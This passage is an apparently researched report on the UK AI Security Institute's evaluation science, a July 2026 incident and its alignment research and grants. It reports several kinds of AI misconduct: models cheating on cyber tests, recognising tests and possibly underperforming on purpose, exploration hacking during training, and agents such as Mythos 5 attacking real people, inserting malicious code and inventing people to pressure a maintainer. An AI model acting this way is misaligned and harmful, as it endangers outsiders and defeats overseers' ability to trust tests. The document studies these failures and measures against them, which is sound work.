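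That team fits Transformer's reading less well. Fraud and child abuse images are serious, but they are not catastrophic or existential risks, and an institute that wanted only to protect its work on such risks would have had little reason to take them on. Ministers wanted help with crimes that voters already cared about. The cyber and biological tests fit Transformer's reading better, since they concern some of the largest harms AI might cause.

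The growth in misuse testing does not by itself prove the critics' main prediction, that such testing would displace research on harms to society. The Trends Report included findings on political persuasion and emotional dependence as well as on weapons and hacking.

Khlaaf's fear that the institute would approve systems after a superficial check has little support in these results. The institute's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and it published how quickly they did so. It also wrote in 2024 that its tests could not show a model to be "safe". But the Trends Report did not name companies, which spared those with the weakest safeguards from public embarrassment. And these tests measure how an attacker could use a model, whereas Khlaaf was worried about attacks on models that the armed forces had come to rely on.

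## How far the institute's tests can be trusted

When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest test network, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences at once. Officials who act that quickly need the result to be right. But any result depends on how the testers word a task, which tools they give the model, how long they let it work and how they grade it.

The institute treated measurement as a subject of its own from early on. In November 2024, the first of its three lines of work was to become "the leading authority on the science of assessing model safety". The 2025 agenda made the science of evaluations a separate strand.

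Time pressure was one reason. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, described a pilot system with three tiers of testing. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including the report. If they produced a worrying result, staff spent another week or two working with the model by hand, and a serious finding led to several weeks of expert testing. But if the automated tests missed a dangerous ability, nobody would run the slower tests that might have found it. AISI wrote that it did not yet know how well results from one tier predicted results from the next.

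### Inspect

The institute writes its tests in Inspect, software it built for its own use and released publicly in April 2024. An evaluator uses Inspect to define the tasks, the model's instructions and tools, and the scoring rule. The software then runs the model through each task, over many steps if necessary, and can use a second model to grade the answers.

In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. In August 2025 it released a toolkit that helps evaluators build sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. It has also released Inspect Scout, which helps them analyse transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook with more of its research software.

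Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. As evidence, they link to the institute's own announcement of the Playbook, not an outside count of users.

Shared software makes results easier to check, because another group can run the same test with the same settings and compare scores. But outside groups can't check every result this way, since the institute keeps its most sensitive tasks private.

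### Weak elicitation and tight budgets

In its elicitation work, the institute gives models better instructions, tools and training. Staff also adjust a model's settings, get around its safeguards and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model work in repeated steps. But AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated user might.

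Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. One tester gives a model plain instructions, and it scores 42%. Another tester spends two weeks improving the tools and instructions, and the same model scores 52%, so it now needs the safeguards. The institute once got a gain of about ten percentage points from such work.

Elicitation can also lead testers to overestimate a model's ability. If they keep adjusting their instructions until the model solves a particular set of tasks, its score on that set will overstate what it can do. The institute therefore develops its instructions on one set of tasks and scores the model on another.

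Limiting test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, has a similar effect to weak elicitation. Evaluators usually cap it, often by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap changed how capable agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to advance.

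The last effect is the least obvious, but a hypothetical test of two models on ten tasks illustrates it. The older model solves four tasks, with or without a larger budget. The newer one solves five under the usual cap and eight with ten times the budget. The measured progress between them is therefore 10 percentage points under the cap and 40 with the larger budget.

Whether a budget cap is reasonable depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. A full attempt on a simulated network with a Claude model cost about $85, and a foreign intelligence service would not stop there. Earlier in 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. Testers still have to set some limit, so a score means little unless they publish the budget with it.

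### Small samples

Long tests are slow and costly, so the institute often makes only ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and its newer version in six, but this doesn't show that the newer version was twice as good. Using a standard 95% interval, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six with about 31% to 83%. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

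The institute's tool HiBayES, released in 2025, can narrow these ranges without more attempts at the same task. It uses hierarchical Bayesian modelling, which starts with an expectation for each task, based partly on results from related tasks, and revises it as results come in.

For example, the model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts might also have made ten attempts at each of four similar tasks, succeeding in 16 of those 40. Because the tasks are alike but not identical, the statistical model might count the 40 attempts as only 20 attempts at the first task, with eight successes. Adding these to the original results gives 11 successes in 30, or 37%. The plausible range is now about 21% to 54%, nearly a third narrower than before.

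Deciding how much the related tasks should count requires care. The statistical model estimates this from the data, giving them a lot of weight if success rates are similar across tasks and little if they are scattered. An evaluator who groups tasks that have little in common may still get a precise but wrong answer.

A hierarchical statistical model can also correct false precision. Suppose an AI model attempts each of ten tasks ten times, and always solves five but never the other five. Treating these as 100 separate results gives a range of about 40% to 60% for its success rate. But the repeats add almost no information about how the AI model would do on a new task, and ten tasks alone give a range of about 24% to 76%.

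More attempts don't remove errors in grading. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly and the grading software accepts one in ten of its wrong answers, it will score 28% however many questions it is asked. The institute calibrates its automated graders against human experts, and in 2025 it published a statistical method for checking them as they grade.

### Cheating and recognising a test

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Broadly, a model cheats when it reaches the right answer in a way the test's designers meant to rule out. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks but gets 15 of the answers through a loophole, its score for the intended skill should be between 45% and 60%, because it might have solved some of the 15 without the loophole.

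Someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether a model cheated, and long tasks produce too many for people to read in full. AISI built Inspect Scout and a newer tool, Transect, to help. It can also be hard to decide how to treat cheating once AISI finds it, because real attackers use loopholes too, and a model that cheats well may be showing an ability that matters.

Another problem is that a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. In April 2026 AISI published an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

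A model that recognised a capability test could deliberately underperform. In a test of conduct, it could behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that tests of conduct have to establish whether a model will misbehave, not only whether it could. If a model misbehaved in 10% of its real work but recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved perfectly in those, testers would see misbehaviour in only about 1% of runs.

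### The July 2026 incident

Four days after the institute published its findings on cheating, agents in one of its tests began acting against people who had nothing to do with the test.

The exercise compared an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

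AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as it normally did, to learn what a capable attacker could achieve with them. The agents had not broken out of their sandbox. AISI had not told them to keep away from outsiders. In some runs it had given them faulty instructions that seemed to leave no legitimate way to finish the task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI wrote that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough.

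The incident also damaged the experiment. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Those runs were not independent, so any success rate calculated from them is less certain than one from the same number of independent runs.

Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. They relied on general monitoring because the institute had no system for watching this test as it ran. The institute notified the people affected and published its account on 4 August. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by the nonprofit METR.

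Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful models. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the institute's report, in which the institute puts much of the blame on its own choices. The institute was also not the only organisation to lose control of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three cases, disclosed by the company on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside evaluator had connected those tests to the internet by mistake, while the institute had connected its own on purpose.

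### What the institute changed

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and worked with the NCSC on three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. New monitoring can flag or block actions during a test. Test designers must assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. They must also limit in advance what it could do and check that the intended solution works. On 1 October the institute announced that it could resume most of its testing.

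During the pause, the institute found a safer way to study the behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it in scenarios simulated entirely by other language models, so no action could reach a real person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

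Simulation also has a drawback, because a model may detect it from small inconsistencies. The institute had allowed internet access partly to make its tests realistic. Every restriction that protects outsiders could make a test easier for a model to recognise and its results harder to apply to ordinary use.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked

The institute and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. The institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the original test in simulation and studied the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons.

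This might suggest an honest mistake, but the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

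Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as one it had disclosed in September. It thought Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time, because it had tried permitted methods first.

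Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought better alignment training might have contributed to the improvement, but the institute could not rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

An earlier result from Anthropic shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the company's simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. If training had changed nothing and Mythos 5.1 behaved well whenever it recognised a simulation, it would need to recognise about five in eight of them to produce the whole improvement. That is a lot, but OpenClaw's success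 in working out where it was makes it hard to dismiss. Better training and better recognition could also each explain part of the fall.

The institute's caution seems justified, because the improvement appeared in the setting where recognition could cause it. Its results for GPT-6 Astra also show that newer models don't always behave better, even in simulation.

### Testing with other governments

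Britain compares methods with other countries through a network of public AI institutes, which governments set up in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2025 the network rejected a proposal to change its name, but by February 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and the network's new name also leaves it out.

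In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The exercise tested how safely models acted as agents and how well they judged other agents' conduct. Its main purpose was to find problems in the method, so the scores mattered less. That was sensible at an early stage, because two governments that get different scores for the same model need to know whether the model or the set-up caused the difference.

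The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance on good practice and listed agent testing among the subjects on which members still had open questions.

### Can a test show that a model is safe?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test establishes a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. A failure is far less informative, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, a larger budget or another attempt. Even a success may not carry over to a different setting.

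The institute's strongest results are those that show that a model can do a task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on the Zero Energy network, and a model with a true success rate below about 78% would do that less than one time in twenty. Weak elicitation or a small computing budget wouldn't overturn the result, since either would mean the model is more capable than it looked. A flaw in the test itself could weaken the result, such as the head start that a setup mistake gave the model.

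A reassuring result needs much more evidence. If a model behaves well in 100 independent runs, it could still misbehave in up to about 3% of cases, on the same one-in-twenty standard. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The 3% figure assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

AISI considers the science too new to offer its tests as certificates of safety. *Early lessons* lists more modest purposes: checking companies' claims independently, helping companies find and fix weaknesses, improving methods, and informing governments. The tests can serve these purposes even if they miss some dangers. An engineer can fix a weakness without knowing how many others remain, and the NCSC could warn organisations about GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing the limits of its ability.

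Criticism of relying on tests before release therefore applies less to the institute than to anyone who treats a passed test as permission to launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that such tests are necessary but argues that they can't be the main means of control. It notes that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only later, while monitoring the model's use inside the company. It recommends putting more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission at intervals. The institute can advise on all of these, but the developer decides when to release a model and has the records of how people use it.

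## Alignment and loss of control: the work that grew

Tests alone can't show that an AI system is safe, so a developer making that claim also needs an argument. Engineers in dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. On 23 August 2024, AISI announced plans to sketch safety cases for AI models more advanced than any that existed at the time, with a focus on loss of control.

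Six months later, "Safety" became "Security" in the institute's name. Its work on AI systems that fail without anyone misusing them grew after the change, although the Center for AI Policy feared at the time that the institute would neglect such failures. The alignment team's agenda of 7 May 2025 is about AI systems that pursue harmful courses of action by themselves, outside human control. In it, AISI warned that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI".

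The safety case a developer needs depends on how capable its system is. For a weak system, the developer can argue that it is unable to cause serious harm. For a stronger one, the developer has to show that monitoring and restrictions would prevent the harm, and eventually that the system would not try to cause it. The institute's staff have worked on these arguments in the same order, publishing a template for inability arguments in November 2024, with cyberattacks as the example, and then a sketch of the argument based on monitoring and restrictions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) was the first detailed attempt at arguing that a system would not try to cause harm.

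### From a gap in the argument to a research question

The alignment team uses safety cases mainly to find out what research is missing. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a promising method of alignment and write the safety case that a developer would need in order to rely on it.
2. Find the claims that nobody can yet support.
3. Turn each gap into a defined question in an established field, such as complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.
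4. Find specialists in that field who don't yet work on alignment, and fund them.

AISI argued that alignment researchers often choose problems because they are interesting or easy to make progress on, and so neglect more important ones. A safety case shows how the problems depend on one another, and so which ones people can work on at the same time. AISI thought the questions already identified could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had.

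A model may behave well in every test but badly in a situation the testers never tried. One gap the team found is how to identify such situations, a problem it calls "eliciting bad contexts". Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can work on this without decoding a whole network. Meanwhile, others can design training methods assuming it will be solved.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases, including the institute's, focus on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. They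 also found that the institute's cyber template supports one claim with evidence but no argument to connect the two.

This criticism applies more to the cyber template than to the alignment sketch, whose main evidence is a theory of how to train the system. But even the alignment sketch starts with a model that has already gone through its first and largest stage of training, so it leaves out the developer's earlier choices.

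### Debate between two AI systems

The sketch is about a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems partly by having people reward good answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, proposed a solution with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.

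*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which relies on an existing code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company is running a different version. The judge only has to check which version the company runs, and doesn't need to understand the whole program.

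If each claim rests on two smaller claims and the debate goes 20 levels deep, the full argument has more than a million end points, but the judge has to settle only one. Honesty should win because a liar has to defend a false claim somewhere, and a capable opponent will steer the debate towards it. In theory, two debaters with unlimited computing power and perfect play could use cross-examination to help a judge with little time settle some questions whose answers would take exponentially long even to check.

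Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which is false. Both sides may know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. The original rules require the honest side to point to the mistake, so it can't win. The researcher Beth Barnes reported this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters.

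The liar's effort may grow polynomially with the size of the problem, while the honest debater's effort to refute the lie grows exponentially. If the liar's effort grows as the cube of the number of parts and the honest debater's doubles with each added part, a problem with 60 parts would take the liar 216,000 steps and the honest debater about a billion billion.

An earlier fix required debaters to write out their complete argument in a form that people could check. In the programming example, the first system would have to document how every part of the code works, which would eliminate most of the saving.

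### The proposed repair

The newer proposal, prover-estimator debate, shifts the burden of proof to the prover. The prover, Alice, divides her argument into claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find the mistake in her argument, she can't show that Bob is wrong, and Bob wins.

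Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 1,000 separate claims all being true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, so Bob doubts the conclusion. If one claim is false and Alice doesn't know which, she has no good challenge to make.

However, Bob could assign the same probabilities even if all 1,000 claims were true. Alice would have to show that 99.9% is too low, which is very hard when the true figure is barely higher. If Bob had said 99.99%, the conclusion would have had a 90% chance of being true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument unstable, because tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones and rejects both.

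Their guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore assumes she can find at least one stable argument. In the example, Alice might find an argument that needs only 900 of the 1,000 claims to be true. Her conclusion would then be almost certain with either set of probabilities. Similarly, a programmer runs many tests so that the case for the program does not depend on any single one.

If a correct answer has no stable argument, the system rejects it rather than accepting a false one, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. An honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice with similar computing power. How much usefulness is lost in practice depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody yet knows.

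The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's co-authors, Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. The correction supports the institute's plan to involve university theorists, but the error is also a reason to be careful about basing a safety decision on a new proof.

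Other researchers have built on the result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob responds to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with a stronger guarantee, in which a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should also centre on learning.

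### What an asymptotic guarantee leaves open

The debate proof is an asymptotic guarantee, the kind of conditional proof that the research agenda aims for. It shows that the system will answer correctly in all but a small fraction of cases if training has reached an equilibrium in which neither debater could do better by changing its approach.

Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. The system would work for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, do what would take a person one to two weeks, and send back a paper. The company would then reset the data centre. The details are hypothetical and often depend on future research.

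The safety case makes four claims, and each needs more than the proof.

| Claim | Support in the sketch | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate well. | A proof that good, efficient strategies exist, and signs that training has levelled off | The system might have held back during training. |
| A system that debates well is nearly always correct. | A proof about the rules of the debate | Arguments might be unstable, and human judges might be wrong. |
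| The system stays honest in use. | Continued training while it works | This does not prevent every error. |
| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm. | A sealed data centre, regular resets and a limited range of questions | The system might choose when to make its errors. |

The first difficulty is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward so that training doesn't change it. For example, it might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning of it. One possible check is to freeze one debater and train the other to beat it. If the frozen debater keeps winning as often as before, it probably was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and called this "a major gap in our current sketch".

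Human judges are another weak point. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but a bias that affects most people would not. The alignment team has therefore suggested rules based on the assumption that judges are wrong about a small, unknown share of questions. If errors on that share could change the result, the system would report uncertainty.

Continued training limits the damage only when no single decision matters much. Suppose one decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, the delay before retraining is k, and the system works for T steps. With a perfect training signal, its total losses compared with an aligned system would grow at most in proportion to ρ × k × √T. If the system works 100 times as long, the limit on total losses rises only tenfold, so the limit on average loss per step falls to a tenth. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is too large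 for this limit to be reassuring.

The remaining errors are also dangerous even when they are rare. An error rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 mistakes in a million answers. Learning theory usually treats such mistakes as random, but a capable system with bad aims could make them in the cases where they would do the most harm.

Buhl and colleagues propose checking each research paper in several debates and using it only if it passes them all. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, only one in 1,000 false papers would pass three. But repeating the checks would not catch a flaw that the system fails to detect every time.

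The alignment team planned experiments on several of these difficulties. One design, called sandwiching, pairs an AI system with a person who is not an expert and tests whether together they can match an expert. In another, one group trains bad aims into a model, and an alignment method has to remove them without information about how the group did it. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody could yet make a strong argument for safety from their sketch, but they value it for showing which problems to work on next.

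### Tests of conduct and self-replication

The institute also began testing the alignment of existing models while continuing its research on control. In November 2025 AISI published findings on three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that was not yet public. By April 2026 it was testing whether leading models would sabotage AI safety research, the main danger considered in the debate sketch. It later used simulations to study why Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders during the July 2026 incident.

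Loss of control depends on both what AI systems can do and what they tend to do. In spring 2025 the institute introduced a benchmark for self-replication, meaning an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet without help. According to AISI, each of the benchmark's 50 tasks covers part of what the system would need to do. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models were getting better at such tasks in controlled settings. This improvement does not show that any model would try to copy itself in ordinary use.

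### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest known investment in alignment is the Alignment Project, a research fund it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Amazon and Anthropic also offered computing resources, and private investors could fund companies that developed alignment methods.

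Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the new fund with other spending. At roughly $20 million, the fund was large for alignment research. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. The fund was not large for public research in general, since ARIA was already spending £59 million on a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

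The fund covers how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm even if they try, and how to build systems that do not try. AISI organised its list of research topics by academic discipline so that a mathematician or an economist could go straight to the relevant part. The Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. AISI acknowledged that many of the alignment questions were about debate and scalable oversight because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those topics most.

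By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. The projects were based in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

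The projects cover several disciplines:

- **Economics.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues study how rules and incentives affect what AI systems do. They also study what changes when a designer can decide what a system remembers and forgets.
- **Physics and training methods.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.
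- **AI design.** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- **Mathematics and statistics.** Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes both.

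Four of the projects are Canadian and receive up to $165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

This range suggests that the institute recruited specialists from outside the usual alignment community, as it had planned. The grant to LawZero is weaker evidence of this, since Bengio was already prominent in AI safety. He also sat on the fund's advisory board, which is an awkward connection, although expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

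The institute promised a second round for summer 2026. It later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several members of the alignment team also left for the nonprofit now called Resolution, whose first large grant was more than four times the size of the whole fund.

These setbacks came more than a year after the renaming, and they do not show that the Center for AI Policy's prediction was right. In the year after February 2025 the institute published an alignment agenda, began to report alignment tests and raised £27 million for outside research. Kyle himself backed the fund as a way to protect the public from "the most serious risks AI could pose". This fits Transformer's view that the new name would leave room for work on catastrophic risk. But the institute had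 announced its safety-case work on loss of control in August 2024, before the renaming, so the growth does not show that the new name protected this work. Other governments, companies and charities supplied part of the £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so Britain's own commitment was smaller than the total.

### Whether the theory can reach real systems

Some people doubt that so much theory will help with real AI systems. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the fund's research agenda "surprisingly theoretical". The evidence on debate partly supports this doubt. In several experiments debate helped judges reach the right answer, but mostly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a text the judge was not allowed to read. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the benefit had not carried over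 to debates in which the judge and the debaters had similar information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) made a similar criticism and proposed that AI systems try to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win.

The theory also leaves out some kinds of knowledge. An experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail but be unable to prove it step by step, and that judgement would be hard to use in a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that an honest debater may still reveal information it should not.

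The institute replies that experiments on today's models may not be enough either, because a more capable model could behave differently. It wants to combine theory with experiments, so that each covers some of the other's weaknesses. In statements AISI published on the fund's website, two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, argue that proofs are especially valuable when something is searching for a way around a safeguard. Buhl and colleagues also expect theory to help people judge alignment methods that AI systems invent.

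These are good reasons to fund theory, but they do not show that debate will work. Researchers discovered the obfuscated-arguments problem in experiments, and only further experiments can show how often it occurs in practice or how many useful arguments are stable.

### Whether the institute duplicates the laboratories

Another objection is that AI companies already employ many alignment researchers, who have more computing power and better access to the models, so public money might pay for work that would happen anyway. Public and company research can be closely linked. For example, Brown-Cohen and another author of the debate paper work at Google DeepMind.

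Resolution replies that the companies rely on an empirical strategy that "leaves promising routes to alignment on the table", especially theoretical ones. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving accepts that the companies' plans might work but argues that nobody has strong evidence that they will. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a similar case for outside research in the UK government's announcement, saying that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

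Resolution and OpenAI both have an interest in this argument, because Resolution raises money for theoretical work and OpenAI gains goodwill from supporting the fund. But the list of projects supports it, since a company would have little commercial reason to pay economists to study incentives for AI systems in general, or to publish the results for its competitors. The risk of duplication is greater for the institute's own alignment team, which now has to distinguish its work from Resolution's as well as the companies'.

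## Society and human influence: what was widened and what was dropped

The critics' main complaint in February 2025 was that the institute was giving up research on how AI affects the public. The institute did stop publishing research on bias, although its attention had begun to shift a year before the renaming. But it did far more work than before on persuasion, emotional dependence and the everyday use of AI.

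### Two experiments on bias

In its founding plan for the institute, the UK government wanted it to test frontier models for "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The plan also suggested developing tools to find bias in companies' training data. These were the only example of future technical tools that the government gave when it announced the institute's launch.

AISI published two experiments on bias in February 2024. The first repeated an outside study and showed that newer image generators produced the same stereotypes as older ones. When researchers asked for "a poor white person", some generators still produced mostly images of people who were not white.

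The institute designed the second experiment itself. Researchers invented teenagers with different interests and personalities, and had a language model act as a friend and recommend a career. They then checked whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

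AISI chose career advice because bias there could affect what a person earns. The difference is striking, but AISI published it as a single example, without naming the model or giving an average for all the teenagers. So the example shows that a model could base its advice on class, but not how often models did so.

AISI promised more work on societal impacts, particularly "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's feelings and beliefs. Four days earlier, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) had described this work as studying how AI systems affect the people who interact with them and what people use them for, without mentioning bias. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, was taking over the work from Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the ethics of machine learning, and this change of staff probably contributed to the new focus.

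It came nine months before Donald Trump won the American election, so it can't have been an attempt to please him. Transformer's political explanation could still account for the February 2025 decision to publicly rule out work on bias.

### The systemic safety grants

The institute also began to look beyond individual models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety". The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explained that the danger from AI depends on both the model and the systems and infrastructure around it. For example, a capability test might measure how well a model can help with a cyberattack, while systemic research would study how well a country's infrastructure could withstand one.

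The first phase opened that October with £4 million for about 20 projects, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* suggested topics such as AI-generated misinformation, critical infrastructure, changes in the labour market and infrastructure for AI agents, but not bias.

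More than 300 applicants competed for the money. As the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* described in April 2025, outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20 to receive up to £200,000 each. Among the successful projects:

- The Alan Turing Institute is studying how false AI-generated content could worsen public disorder during a security incident.
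- Researchers at Oxford, McGill and the Canadian institute Mila are building AI agents to help people judge whether information is reliable.
- A team led from Southampton is studying how AI can work out where someone is from a photograph, and how to prevent it.
- Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London is studying the skills that workplaces need to deal with AI risks.
- Ulster University is examining the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.

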